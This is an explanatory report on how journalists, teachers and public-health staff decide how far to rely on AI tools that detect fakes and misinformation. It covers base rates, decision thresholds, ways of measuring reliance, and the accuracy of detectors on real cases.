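# How journalists, educators and public-health workers decide how far to rely on AI disinformation detectors

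## What are AI disinformation detectors, and who uses them at work?

An AI disinformation detector is software that automatically assesses whether content is faked, machine-generated, false or misleading. The content may be a photograph, a voice recording, an essay, a single factual claim or a stream of social-media posts. The detector returns a verdict, such as "fake" or "real", and often a confidence score, which looks like the probability that the verdict is right but may not be. The name overstates what these tools can do, because disinformation is falsehood spread on purpose and no detector can determine intent from a file.

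Journalists and fact-checkers run detectors on pictures and claims that reach them from social media. Educators use them on student writing and sometimes on material for class. Public-health workers use related software to monitor public conversation for rumours, such as those about a vaccine. In each of these jobs, a person still makes the decision, and the software's result is one piece of evidence.

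### Machine-made, authentic or true

Someone who asks whether an item is fake may be asking whether a machine made it, whether it is authentic, or whether it is true. The answers can differ for the same item. In March 2026, after fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, an account on X posted genuine video of the fire with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), the chatbot Grok backed the caption. When another user asked about a real photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated.

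The video was an authentic recording of a real fire, but its caption falsely placed the fire in Tel Aviv. A perfect detector of synthetic video would have correctly passed the clip, and a user who took that result as support for the caption would have been misled. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, showed that the caption was false by matching the clip to a video that the BBC had also used and tracing the photograph to a street near the station.

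*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, distinguishes authentication from verification. Authentication establishes that an item is what someone says it is, such as an unaltered photograph from a given camera, while verification establishes that the claim attached to it is true. The report gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator can show that the photograph is real and still not know whether the metal came from an Iranian missile. Reporters at the New York Times had to ask experts about that.

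Time and place don't fit neatly into either category. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) treats accurate information about when and where a camera took a picture as a matter of authenticity. On that reading, the Tel Aviv caption was also an authentication problem, and trustworthy location data in the file would have exposed it, though such data could not have identified the missile.

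An item can also be partly machine-made and still show a real event. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) describes a photograph that the US congressman posted in late November 2026, showing him watching football with his father. OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark in it. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and he posted the original with those photos blocked out. That version had no watermark, and a second detector rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content. The explanation is Khanna's own, though it fits both results. OpenAI describes its tool as a check for signs that its products "processed" a file, which is a weaker finding than that they generated the scene.

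### What goes in and what comes out

Detectors of synthetic or altered media take an image, an audio file or a video and return a label, usually with a score. Most are classifiers, programs that developers train on many real and fake examples until they can sort new ones. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe the task as deciding whether the statistical patterns in a file fit natural capture or synthetic generation better. The clues may lie in the texture of one frame or in the way a face moves between frames. Fakes also differ in what they alter. A face swap keeps the real background, a lip-sync edit changes mainly the mouth, a voice clone has no picture, and a text-to-video model generates the entire scene. Gazis and colleagues trace many failures in practice to people treating all of this as a single classification problem. Platforms also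 make detection harder by compressing and resizing files, which alters these clues.

Detectors of machine-written text estimate how much of a passage a language model wrote. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the Verification Assistant, part of a browser plugin from the news agency AFP and its research partners. The detector shows a percentage on a gauge and sorts every sentence into one of four bands, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated". *US judge rules for fact checkers*, from the digital-deception newsletter Indicator, recommends a commercial text detector, Pangram, for surveying large collections but advises against definitive calls on single articles. Editors and teachers are judging a single text when they check one suspicious submission or essay.

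A full automated fact-checking system picks out the claims in a text that are worth checking, retrieves evidence on each, and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Some of the tools that fact-checkers use retrieve evidence but return no verdict of their own. LatAm Journalism Review's *Five tools to detect, analyze and counter disinformation* explains that users of Google's Fact Check Explorer can enter a phrase or a link to learn whether anyone has already checked it. The Verification Assistant compares the first 100 characters of a text, as a stand-in for its headline, with a database of debunked claims, and displays matches that score above 40 with a link to the original debunk. The score ranks how relevant a match is, not how likely the claim is to be false, and a new rumour will have no matches.

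Source-credibility ratings apply to the publisher of an item, regardless of what the item says. The same assistant marks a web address with "Warning" if a list names the site as unreliable, and with "Mention" if the site has only appeared in a debunk. On social media, it rates the account rather than the platform. These ratings are useful background, but unreliable sites sometimes publish true information.

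Health agencies use social listening, the systematic monitoring of public conversation, to find questions, rumours and false claims. The tool takes in posts, comments or search queries, and a classifier sorts them by subject, tone or likely falsity. The tool then reports topics, with counts, trends and sometimes alerts. Users mostly see totals, so it is hard for them to notice when any one post is misclassified.

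Provenance and watermark checks instead look for a signal that a camera or generator deliberately put into the file. The main provenance standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology companies and newsrooms. A camera or program that supports C2PA attaches signed data stating the file's origin, and editing software adds a record of later changes. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the image or sound itself that people can't see or hear. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), signed data can hold more information than a watermark but is more likely to be lost when a file is uploaded, resized or screenshotted.

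A detected signal is strong evidence that a particular company's tool handled the file, but "not detected" rules out almost nothing, because neither kind of signal survives everything. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, lists possible reasons for that result: stripped data, a degraded watermark, an older model, or another firm's generator. Cropping alone can be enough. In a Reuters test cited by Indicator, Meta's detector missed 22 of 40 cropped images from Meta's own generator. Someone can also deliberately cause a misleading positive result. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, analyses "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

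General chatbots are the loosest kind of detector. A user can ask one any of the three questions about any item and get an answer in fluent prose, often without a score or a stated method. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims its staff were checking, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. This count doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include the number of correct answers. Google objected that the trial used outdated models, and OpenAI objected that it used a developer channel and supplied links to posts instead of the underlying image or video files. The errors still went in both directions, with models calling AI-generated pictures real and one calling genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.

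Fact-checkers combine these tools. Lead Stories checked a picture of a veiled airport-security agent in December 2026 with OpenAI's tool, which detected a watermark, and then with the commercial detector Hive, which gave a score of 99.2%. It then examined the picture itself and found that a welcome sign lacked the word "the" (*FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport*, 2026). Software makers have also begun to bundle different kinds of tools. AFP's plugin has more than 140,000 users. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference and found that about 61% used the plugin often or very often, though its keenest users are likely to attend such a conference. The Associated Press sells other newsrooms AP Verify, the platform its own staff use, which puts location-finding, transcription, a text detector and a chatbot in one browser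 window, according to NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025).

Watermarks should become more common, at least in Europe, because the EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark their generators' output in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

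### Two errors and what they cost

A false positive is a genuine or true item that the detector flags as fake or false. A false negative is a fake or false item that it passes as genuine or true. Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the question it is used to answer. For example, the watermark in Khanna's photograph correctly indicated AI processing, but it had the same effect as a false positive on anyone who took it as proof that the scene never happened.

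How often a user meets each error also depends on the base rate, the share of fake or false items among those the user checks. A fact-checker who looks only at pictures that readers have already reported probably has a high base rate. A lecturer who runs every essay from an honest class through a detector has a low one, and a larger share of the flagged essays will be innocent because there are more innocent essays to flag by mistake. The base rate is seldom clear from published figures. Pangram reported traces of AI in more than 40% of 46,243 LinkedIn snippets that users of its browser extension had tested. But people test what they already suspect, as Indicator points out, so the share across all of LinkedIn is likely to be lower.

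A journalist uses the detector's verdict to decide whether to publish an item, hold it, or debunk it. A false negative can lead the outlet to publish a fake under its own name, even when the item comes from a reputable supplier. The German broadcaster DW reported that AI-manipulated pictures had reached the television company RTL and the magazine Der Spiegel. Both got them from established photo agencies, which got them from a French agency. According to Der Spiegel, the French agency got them from an Iranian one called SalamPix. With a false positive, the journalist loses a true story or, worse, the outlet denounces real evidence. Journalists at the workshop behind *Holding the Line* found little use in a rating of 70%, because they must either run the picture or not.

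Educators decide which sources to teach from and whether to accept or question a student's work. When they choose sources, a false negative means teaching a fabrication as fact, while a false positive only means losing a good source. When they assess student work, a false negative gives credit for writing the student did not do. A false positive puts an honest student under suspicion, with little besides drafts and notes to use as a defence.

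Public-health workers have to decide whether to respond to a rumour or leave it alone. *RESIST 3* (Pamment), a framework for government communicators, is the nearest thing Britain has to a common procedure. It starts with recognising and monitoring manipulated information, then moves to analysing it, and only then to choosing a response. If the software misses a rumour, people may refuse a vaccine or take a useless remedy before anyone answers it. A false alarm wastes staff time if someone reads the posts and drops the matter. It does more harm if the agency acts on it, because a public rebuttal may carry an obscure claim to a larger audience, and an agency that denies a true report of a side effect loses trust it will need later. A monitoring team can therefore tolerate many false alarms, far more than a teacher about to accuse a student, provided somebody reads the posts before the agency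 responds.

### The liar's dividend

The law scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit some people gain when the public doubts genuine evidence. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss real evidence as fake and escape its consequences. Rebutting that claim can take days, even though making it takes almost no effort.

Detectors are poorly suited to rebutting claims that a real image is fake. In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and detection tools eventually identified it as fake by its watermark. Days later his office released an authentic photograph. According to *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026), some forensic tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could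 prove it genuine. Social-media users claimed that it was AI-generated or that it dated from the senator's hospital stay in 2023. To answer them in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, McCullough (2026) had to consult several forensic experts and look for earlier copies of the photograph.

A wrong verdict makes a real image even easier to dismiss. In 2025 Grok misidentified a new Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014, and DW found many people on X repeating the answer to dismiss the photograph.

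People who dismiss real evidence as fake are not always lying. After US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the country's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labelled it AI-generated, which left the bereaved having to prove that their dead were real. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. The people behind those accounts may well have believed what they wrote, given the Iranian state's record of dismissing evidence as fabrication. Gazis and colleagues use a separate term, evidentiary erosion, for the general process by which real recordings become easier to doubt, which perhaps fits Minab better than the liar's dividend does.

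Provenance records are often missing in cases like these, where they would help most. Schellmann and Kshirsagar note that news organisations deliberately send some photographers into hostile places with cameras that lack C2PA, because a government could use the data it embeds to track them.

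## What does it mean to rely on a detector to the right degree?

A journalist who reads a detector's verdict on a picture has to decide how far it should change her mind. That depends on how often such verdicts are right for that kind of picture. What she should do next also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Her general opinion of the tool is a separate matter, though it may well affect what she does.

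### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for describing reliance comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person does. In their account, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A fact-checker on deadline, for example, may skip a detector they trust. People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

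*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on faked portraits in which participants' stated trust did not predict whether they followed the AI's verdict. A survey in which teachers say they trust a detector is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

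Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the tool can do, and they add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the tool's capability changes. If a text detector performs much worse on a short paragraph than on a long essay, a teacher who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or time. Someone using a browser plugin that combines a text detector with a search of old debunks should judge each function separately, and may need to revise their judgement of the detector when a new generator comes out.

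People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call excessive reliance "misuse", which doesn't imply malice, and neglect of a useful tool "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is the operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Recent studies of AI advice mostly use the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" instead.

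Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to the output even when contrary evidence is available. An editor shows this bias if she reads "real" on the screen and doesn't look for an earlier copy of the photograph. But not everyone who follows a wrong verdict is biased, since the vendor may have given them a false accuracy figure, or the verdict may have been the best evidence they could get. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, refer cautiously to operators' "apparent" over-reliance.

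Algorithm aversion, by contrast, leads people to rely on a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015 after experiments in which people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes the aversion as treating a system's advice as inferior, and lists people's confidence in deciding unaided as another reason they avoid such systems. Refusing to use a detector is sometimes reasonable, though, because some detectors are unreliable.

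### Acting on an alarm, relaxing without one

A user may respond sensibly to a detector's "fake" verdicts but badly to its "real" ones, or the reverse. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), the engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense of the word, is taking no precautions when it doesn't. For a deepfake detector, compliance means treating a flagged item as fake and reliance means treating an unflagged one as genuine.

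Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance with a tool's alarms should depend on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right. Reliance on its all-clears should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right. A lecturer who has learned to doubt every flag may still take a low score as proof that the student wrote the essay. In *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2024) fears that people will likewise trust a video because it has not been flagged. He cites research on the "implied truth effect", in which misinformation without a warning label gains credibility once other items carry labels.

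In practice, people don't keep the two separate. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 undergraduates look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. When only 75% of the red cues were right, the students stopped using the green ones as well, although 90% of those were. Lowering the accuracy of the green cues did not change how students responded to red. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a similar asymmetry among 32 students who steered a cursor while watching a gauge. Students who got frequent false alarms steered worse even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves.

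So users of a detector with many false positives may also lose confidence in its clean results, even if those are accurate. Neither experiment involved faked media or professionals. In the digit task, the students did worse in every condition than they would have by always following the cues, so they relied on them too little.

### What a "fake" verdict is worth

The predictive values depend on the base rate as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. A newsroom runs 1,000 items through it, and 5% of them are fake. The detector flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine items, so only 45 of its 140 "fake" verdicts, or 32%, are right. If half the items were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 genuine items, and 90% of its "fake" verdicts would be right.

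| Fakes among 1,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | "Fake" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |

The detector adds less to the figures in the last column than their size suggests. At a base rate of 5%, an item has a 95% chance of being genuine before anyone runs the detector, and a "real" verdict raises that to 99.4%.

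Many people, including experts, misjudge what a positive test result means because they overlook how common the condition is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast-cancer screening. A mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women sounds reliable, but if 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. When asked for that figure, physicians often give the detection rate instead.

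The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that an item is fake are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A "fake" verdict is nine times as likely for a fake item (90%) as for a genuine one (10%). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the verdict is as evidence. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives 9 to 19, which is 9 chances in 28, or 32% again. If the starting odds are even, the result is 9 to 1, or 90%. A "real" verdict divides the odds by nine, so 1 to 19 becomes 1 to 171.

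In the odds form, the user also has to supply the starting odds, which the detector's verdict then raises or lowers. These needn't be the average for the whole newsroom. A clip from a week-old anonymous account may deserve odds of 1 to 1 that it is fake before any test. One from a photographer the picture desk has known for years may deserve perhaps 1 to 500, which a "fake" verdict would raise only to 9 to 500, a probability of just under 2%. This assumes that the rates of 90% and 10% hold for the item in hand, which they may not if the file is heavily compressed or comes from an unfamiliar generator.

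A detector's confidence score can depend on how common fakes were in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer adjusts a detector's scores on a test set that is half fake, until exactly 90% of the items scoring "90%" are fake. In a newsroom where one item in twenty is fake, an item with the same score has only about a 32% chance of being fake.

Low base rates have long been a problem for alarm designers. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that collisions are so rare that even if a warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, many of which they attribute to a failure to consider the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses.

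### When to act on it

A 32% chance that an item is fake is a good reason for some actions and a terrible reason for others. Call the probability p, after taking the verdict into account. Let C_FP be the cost of treating a genuine item as fake, let C_FN be the cost of treating a fake as genuine, and count a right decision as costing nothing. Treating the item as fake is a mistake only if it is genuine, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is fake, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Treating it as fake is the better choice when

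p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A lecturer who thinks that accusing an honest student is 19 times as bad as missing a dishonest one has a threshold of 19/20, or 95%. If one essay in twenty is machine-written, she starts from odds of 1 to 19. To reach 19 to 1, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361, and the detector in the example provides a ratio of nine. Even if half the class had cheated, its verdict would leave her 90% sure, which is below her threshold.

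A public-health team that monitors rumours may think that missing a dangerous one is nine times as bad as spending a minute on a harmless post. It should then open any post with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a 32% chance is more than enough. The threshold for issuing a public rebuttal would be much higher, because a mistaken rebuttal does more harm. Nobody can say exactly how bad each error is, but a rough ratio is often enough. For example, a 32% chance is too low to justify an accusation if one thinks that a false accusation is at least half as bad as a missed case.

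Most professionals can also investigate. Suppose another check costs K and always settles the question. Checking is better than letting the item through if K is less than p × C_FN, and better than treating it as fake if K is less than (1 − p) × C_FP. The user should therefore check whenever p lies between K/C_FN and 1 − K/C_FP. If each error costs ten times as much as the check, that range runs from 10% to 90%. In the newsroom example, the journalist would look for the original after a "fake" verdict, when p is 32%, but not after a "real" verdict, when p is 0.6%.

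Wiczorek and Meyer write in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) that people whose alarm is often wrong tend to cross-check it instead of ignoring it if they can see the underlying data. In their own experiment, 72 students could give up a few points for a second look at an image. They did so more often when the researchers described the task as cancer screening than as sorting tissue.

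The developer has usually already set the threshold, the score at which the label changes from "real" to "fake". Dixon and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on how common the thing being detected is and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. These differ between a fact-checking desk and a university, so one default threshold is unlikely to suit both.

### Why a second detector may add little

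Running a second detector can give stronger evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, a second "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that the item is fake by nine again. Odds that start at 1 to 19 become 81 to 19 after two flags, which is a probability of 81%.

That multiplication is valid only if the detectors are independent among genuine items and also among fakes, meaning that within each group one detector's verdict gives no clue to the other's. Detectors with shared weaknesses fail this condition. Suppose the second detector flags 60%, instead of 10%, of the 95 genuine items that the first wrongly flags, because the same odd lighting or compression confuses both, and that it also flags 95% of the 45 fakes that the first caught. About 43 fakes and 57 genuine items then have two flags, so the chance that such an item is fake is 43%. If the second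 detector always copied the first, the chance would stay at 32%.

There are good reasons to expect different detectors to make some of the same errors. Harris points out that detection algorithms can at best recognise fakes whose flaws resemble those in their training sets. Detectors trained on similar collections will tend to miss fakes from the same new generator, so two "real" verdicts on its output may be hardly better evidence than one. He also describes a detector that looks for unrealistic lighting and flags an authentic video shot in unusual light. Another detector that uses the same cue would probably flag it too.

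Evidence of a different kind is more valuable because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason. When Lead Stories checked the picture of the veiled airport agent, it found a watermark, a classifier's score and a misworded sign, and it is hard to think of one fault that would produce all three in a genuine photograph. Two editors who have read the same detector's output are closer to one independent source than to two. So are an editor who suspects a face because of its smooth skin and a detector that responds to smooth skin.

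### Measuring reliance in experiments

Researchers can't judge whether people give a detector's verdicts the right weight simply by counting how often people agree with it. In the newsroom with 5% fakes, the detector passes 860 of the 1,000 items as genuine, so an editor who never opened it and called everything genuine would agree with it 86% of the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues set out the general problem with a few equations. If a tool is right on 70 of 100 items and a user follows it on 70, her agreement with the tool is 70%, but her accuracy depends on which recommendations she follows. If she follows the 70 correct ones and overrides the 30 wrong ones, all her decisions are right. If she follows the 30 wrong ones and 40 of the correct ones, only 40 are right. If she chooses at random which to follow, she can expect 58 to be right, fewer than the 70 she would get by following every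 recommendation.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two finer measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. Both measure how much the tool influenced people, but not whether that influence was good.

Schemmer and colleagues propose a design that does. Participants judge an item alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The researchers set aside every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the tool or on their own judgement. From the rest they calculate two measures:

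- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the participant switches to the advice, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which the participant keeps the first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Suppose a fact-checker disagrees with a detector on 40 pictures, and the detector is right about 30 of them. She switches to its answer on 18 of those 30, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. She keeps her own answer on 7 of the 10 it gets wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. Someone who always switched would score 1 and 0, and someone who never switched would score 0 and 1. Someone who switched at random, however often, would get two scores that add up to about 1. The fact-checker's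 scores add up to 1.3, which shows that she can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

These measures score each case by its outcome, which can be unfair to the user. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all of a tool's errors are random and it is more accurate than the user, the best policy is to follow it every time. Relative self-reliance would then be zero, even though the user had done nothing wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this by comparing the user's performance with that of someone who optimally combined their own prediction with the AI's. This benchmark reflects what was achievable with the available information, which is closer to what calibrated reliance means.

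The design also differs from how people often work. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in many real decisions, people don't make an independent judgement before seeing the AI's, and that making them commit to an answer first may anchor them to it. A teacher, for example, may well see the detector's score before reading the essay. The design also leaves out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, yet *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. A journalist who suspects a fake may stop checking once the detector agrees, and a study with this design wouldn't count that as over-reliance even if both were wrong.

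### Vigilance towards an instrument

People had to decide how far to believe others long before there were detectors. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they must have ways to avoid being misled. Listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and honest. They also check the message itself, for example by considering whether it fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are good. Sperber and colleagues contrast this vigilance with blind trust but consider it compatible with trust itself.

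Something similar may hold for machines. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment on people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, which the researchers had not expected. One possible explanation is that trusting people are better at matching their trust to what the machine can do, though Lee and See leave that for further study.

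Only some of these checks work on a detector. A bare "fake, 92%" contains no argument to examine. The user should ask whether the verdict fits everything else known about the item, but the answer depends partly on the user's own convictions. Harris observes that when someone rejects an unwelcome verdict, it is hard to tell motivated reasoning from the legitimate use of prior beliefs. Honesty is a property of the company that sells the detector, not of the detector itself.

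Deciding how far to rely on a detector therefore depends mostly on checking the source, and Lee and See's three grounds for trust in automation are a useful guide to what to check. Performance is what the tool has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within that. A picture desk can make several such checks without seeing inside the model. It can run the detector on a few dozen files whose origin it knows, including its own photographers' work after it has been sent through a messaging app. It can find out which generators the developer trained the detector on and when. It can also crop or recompress a file to see whether the verdict changes, since a verdict that changes for no good reason deserves little weight.

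Working out how far to rely on a detector requires knowing the right answers, which are scarce. Zhou and colleagues point out that people who check images outside a laboratory usually can't compare the detector's verdict with the truth. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a lecturer may never learn whether a student wrote an essay. If she treats the detector's verdict as the answer, the detector will seem to be right every time.

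### Harris's argument about autonomy

Harris has a deeper objection, which would apply even to an accurate detector. He argues that relying on deepfake detectors threatens epistemic autonomy, roughly the ability to run one's own intellectual life. Video let people see far more for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. Deepfakes put that at risk, but Harris thinks that relying on detectors to restore it may do more harm than the deepfakes themselves.

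He defends a kind of autonomy that lets people depend on others, as long as their choice of whom to depend on reflects their own beliefs and values. A stricter kind, which would require them to rely on nobody, would leave them with very few beliefs or, more likely, with many bad ones, as happens to conspiracy theorists who "do their own research". He thinks typical users of a detector lack even the broader kind of autonomy, because they don't know how the detector works or who made it, and they have little trust in the technology industry. If people can no longer spot fakes by eye, these users will have to set aside what they see in favour of a label they can't understand.

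The natural reply is that people already read the time from clocks they couldn't build and accept diagnoses they couldn't make. Harris anticipates part of this reply. Someone who believes a clock because its owner vouched for it is relying indirectly on the owner, so reliance on a detector isn't harmless just because the detector is an instrument. But he adds that such dependence can fade as the user confirms that the instrument is accurate, which people can easily do with a clock but seldom with a detector.

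He also gives three reasons why detectors are worse than AI in medical diagnosis. First, medical training increasingly covers the principles and reliability of diagnostic algorithms, but the public gets no comparable preparation for deepfake detectors. Second, many disputed videos are political matters, unlike tumours. Third, diagnostic AI handles particular kinds of data, while a detector can cast doubt on video of anything. People who rely on a detector may therefore stop treating their own eyes as a way of knowing what a video shows.

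Of the three reasons, lack of training is the easiest to remedy, at least at work. Harris allows that someone who knows a detector's training process or track record well may rely on it without losing autonomy, and a newsroom that has tested its tool could meet that condition. The political nature of the material is harder to avoid, and journalists see more political material than most people. The last reason is the most doubtful. If convincing fakes are common, unaided viewing really has become a poorer source of knowledge, and a person who thinks so is right. The fakes caused this, and a good detector would partly reverse it. Harris's worry still applies where a detector creates more doubt than the fakes warrant, for instance by flagging many authentic videos.

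He considers the loss of autonomy a significant drawback but not a decisive objection, and he describes a way to use detectors that mostly avoids it. A viewer who trusts her own eyes more than the software can still treat an unexpected flag as a reason to look again, and she may get better at spotting fakes by comparing her judgements with the tool's results. This works while fakes contain flaws that a person can find. Once they don't, she has to turn to evidence outside the footage, such as who filmed it and whether anyone else was there.

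## How accurate are the detectors on real cases?

To decide how far to trust a detector, a user needs to know what share of fakes it misses and what share of genuine items it wrongly flags, for the kind of item being checked. Vendors' advertised accuracy is a poor substitute. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found that several companies claimed more than 98% or 99% accuracy, while four of the commercial tools they tested on political images scored below 65%. Much of the gap arises because most developers test on fakes that researchers made in a laboratory, while users mostly check files that have already circulated online.

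### Laboratory fakes and circulating ones

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how open-source detectors performed on real cases and on the datasets the detectors' developers had originally used. The real cases were images, audio and video that people had suspected of being fake in 2024. They came largely from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and fact-checkers that later opened to the public. A team of seven labelled the items, mainly by tracing sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded any they couldn't settle.

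Chandra and colleagues compared results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On the circulating material, AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The table shows the open-source detector that did best on this material in each medium, and the most accurate commercial tool. They don't report false-positive rates for the commercial tools, so the last column gives approximate rates inferred from their other figures.

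| Medium | Fake / genuine items | Best open-source AUC, original data → circulating material | Best commercial tool: fakes missed | Best commercial tool: genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 964 / 1,072 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 23% | about 21% |
| Audio | 710 / 1,110 | 1.00 → 0.58 | 16% | about 7% |
| Images | 1,208 / 767 | 0.94 → 0.56 | 21% | about 4% |

The open-source detectors were close to useless on this material. The video detector in the table missed half the fakes and flagged 31% of the genuine videos. The audio detector labelled everything fake, and the image detector flagged 99% of the genuine images.

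The commercial tools' verdicts were informative, but how informative depended on the medium. In the odds form from the previous section, a "fake" verdict from the best image tool multiplies the odds that the item is fake by about 20, compared with about 13 for audio and less than four for video. A "real" verdict divides those odds by three to six in all three media.

These figures may understate how accurate the detectors are in everyday use, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves. The audio results may be too high, because the labels depend partly on the kind of tool being tested. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

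Lin and colleagues tested newer versions of some of the same companies' tools in September 2025, on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political fakes, most of them American. Reality Defender, a commercial detector, was right on 93.5% of the images and missed 5.5% of the fakes. Videos were much harder to classify, and labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. One of them, Hive, missed 66% of the fake videos. The collection contained only a few dozen genuine items, so the test provides little evidence about false positives.

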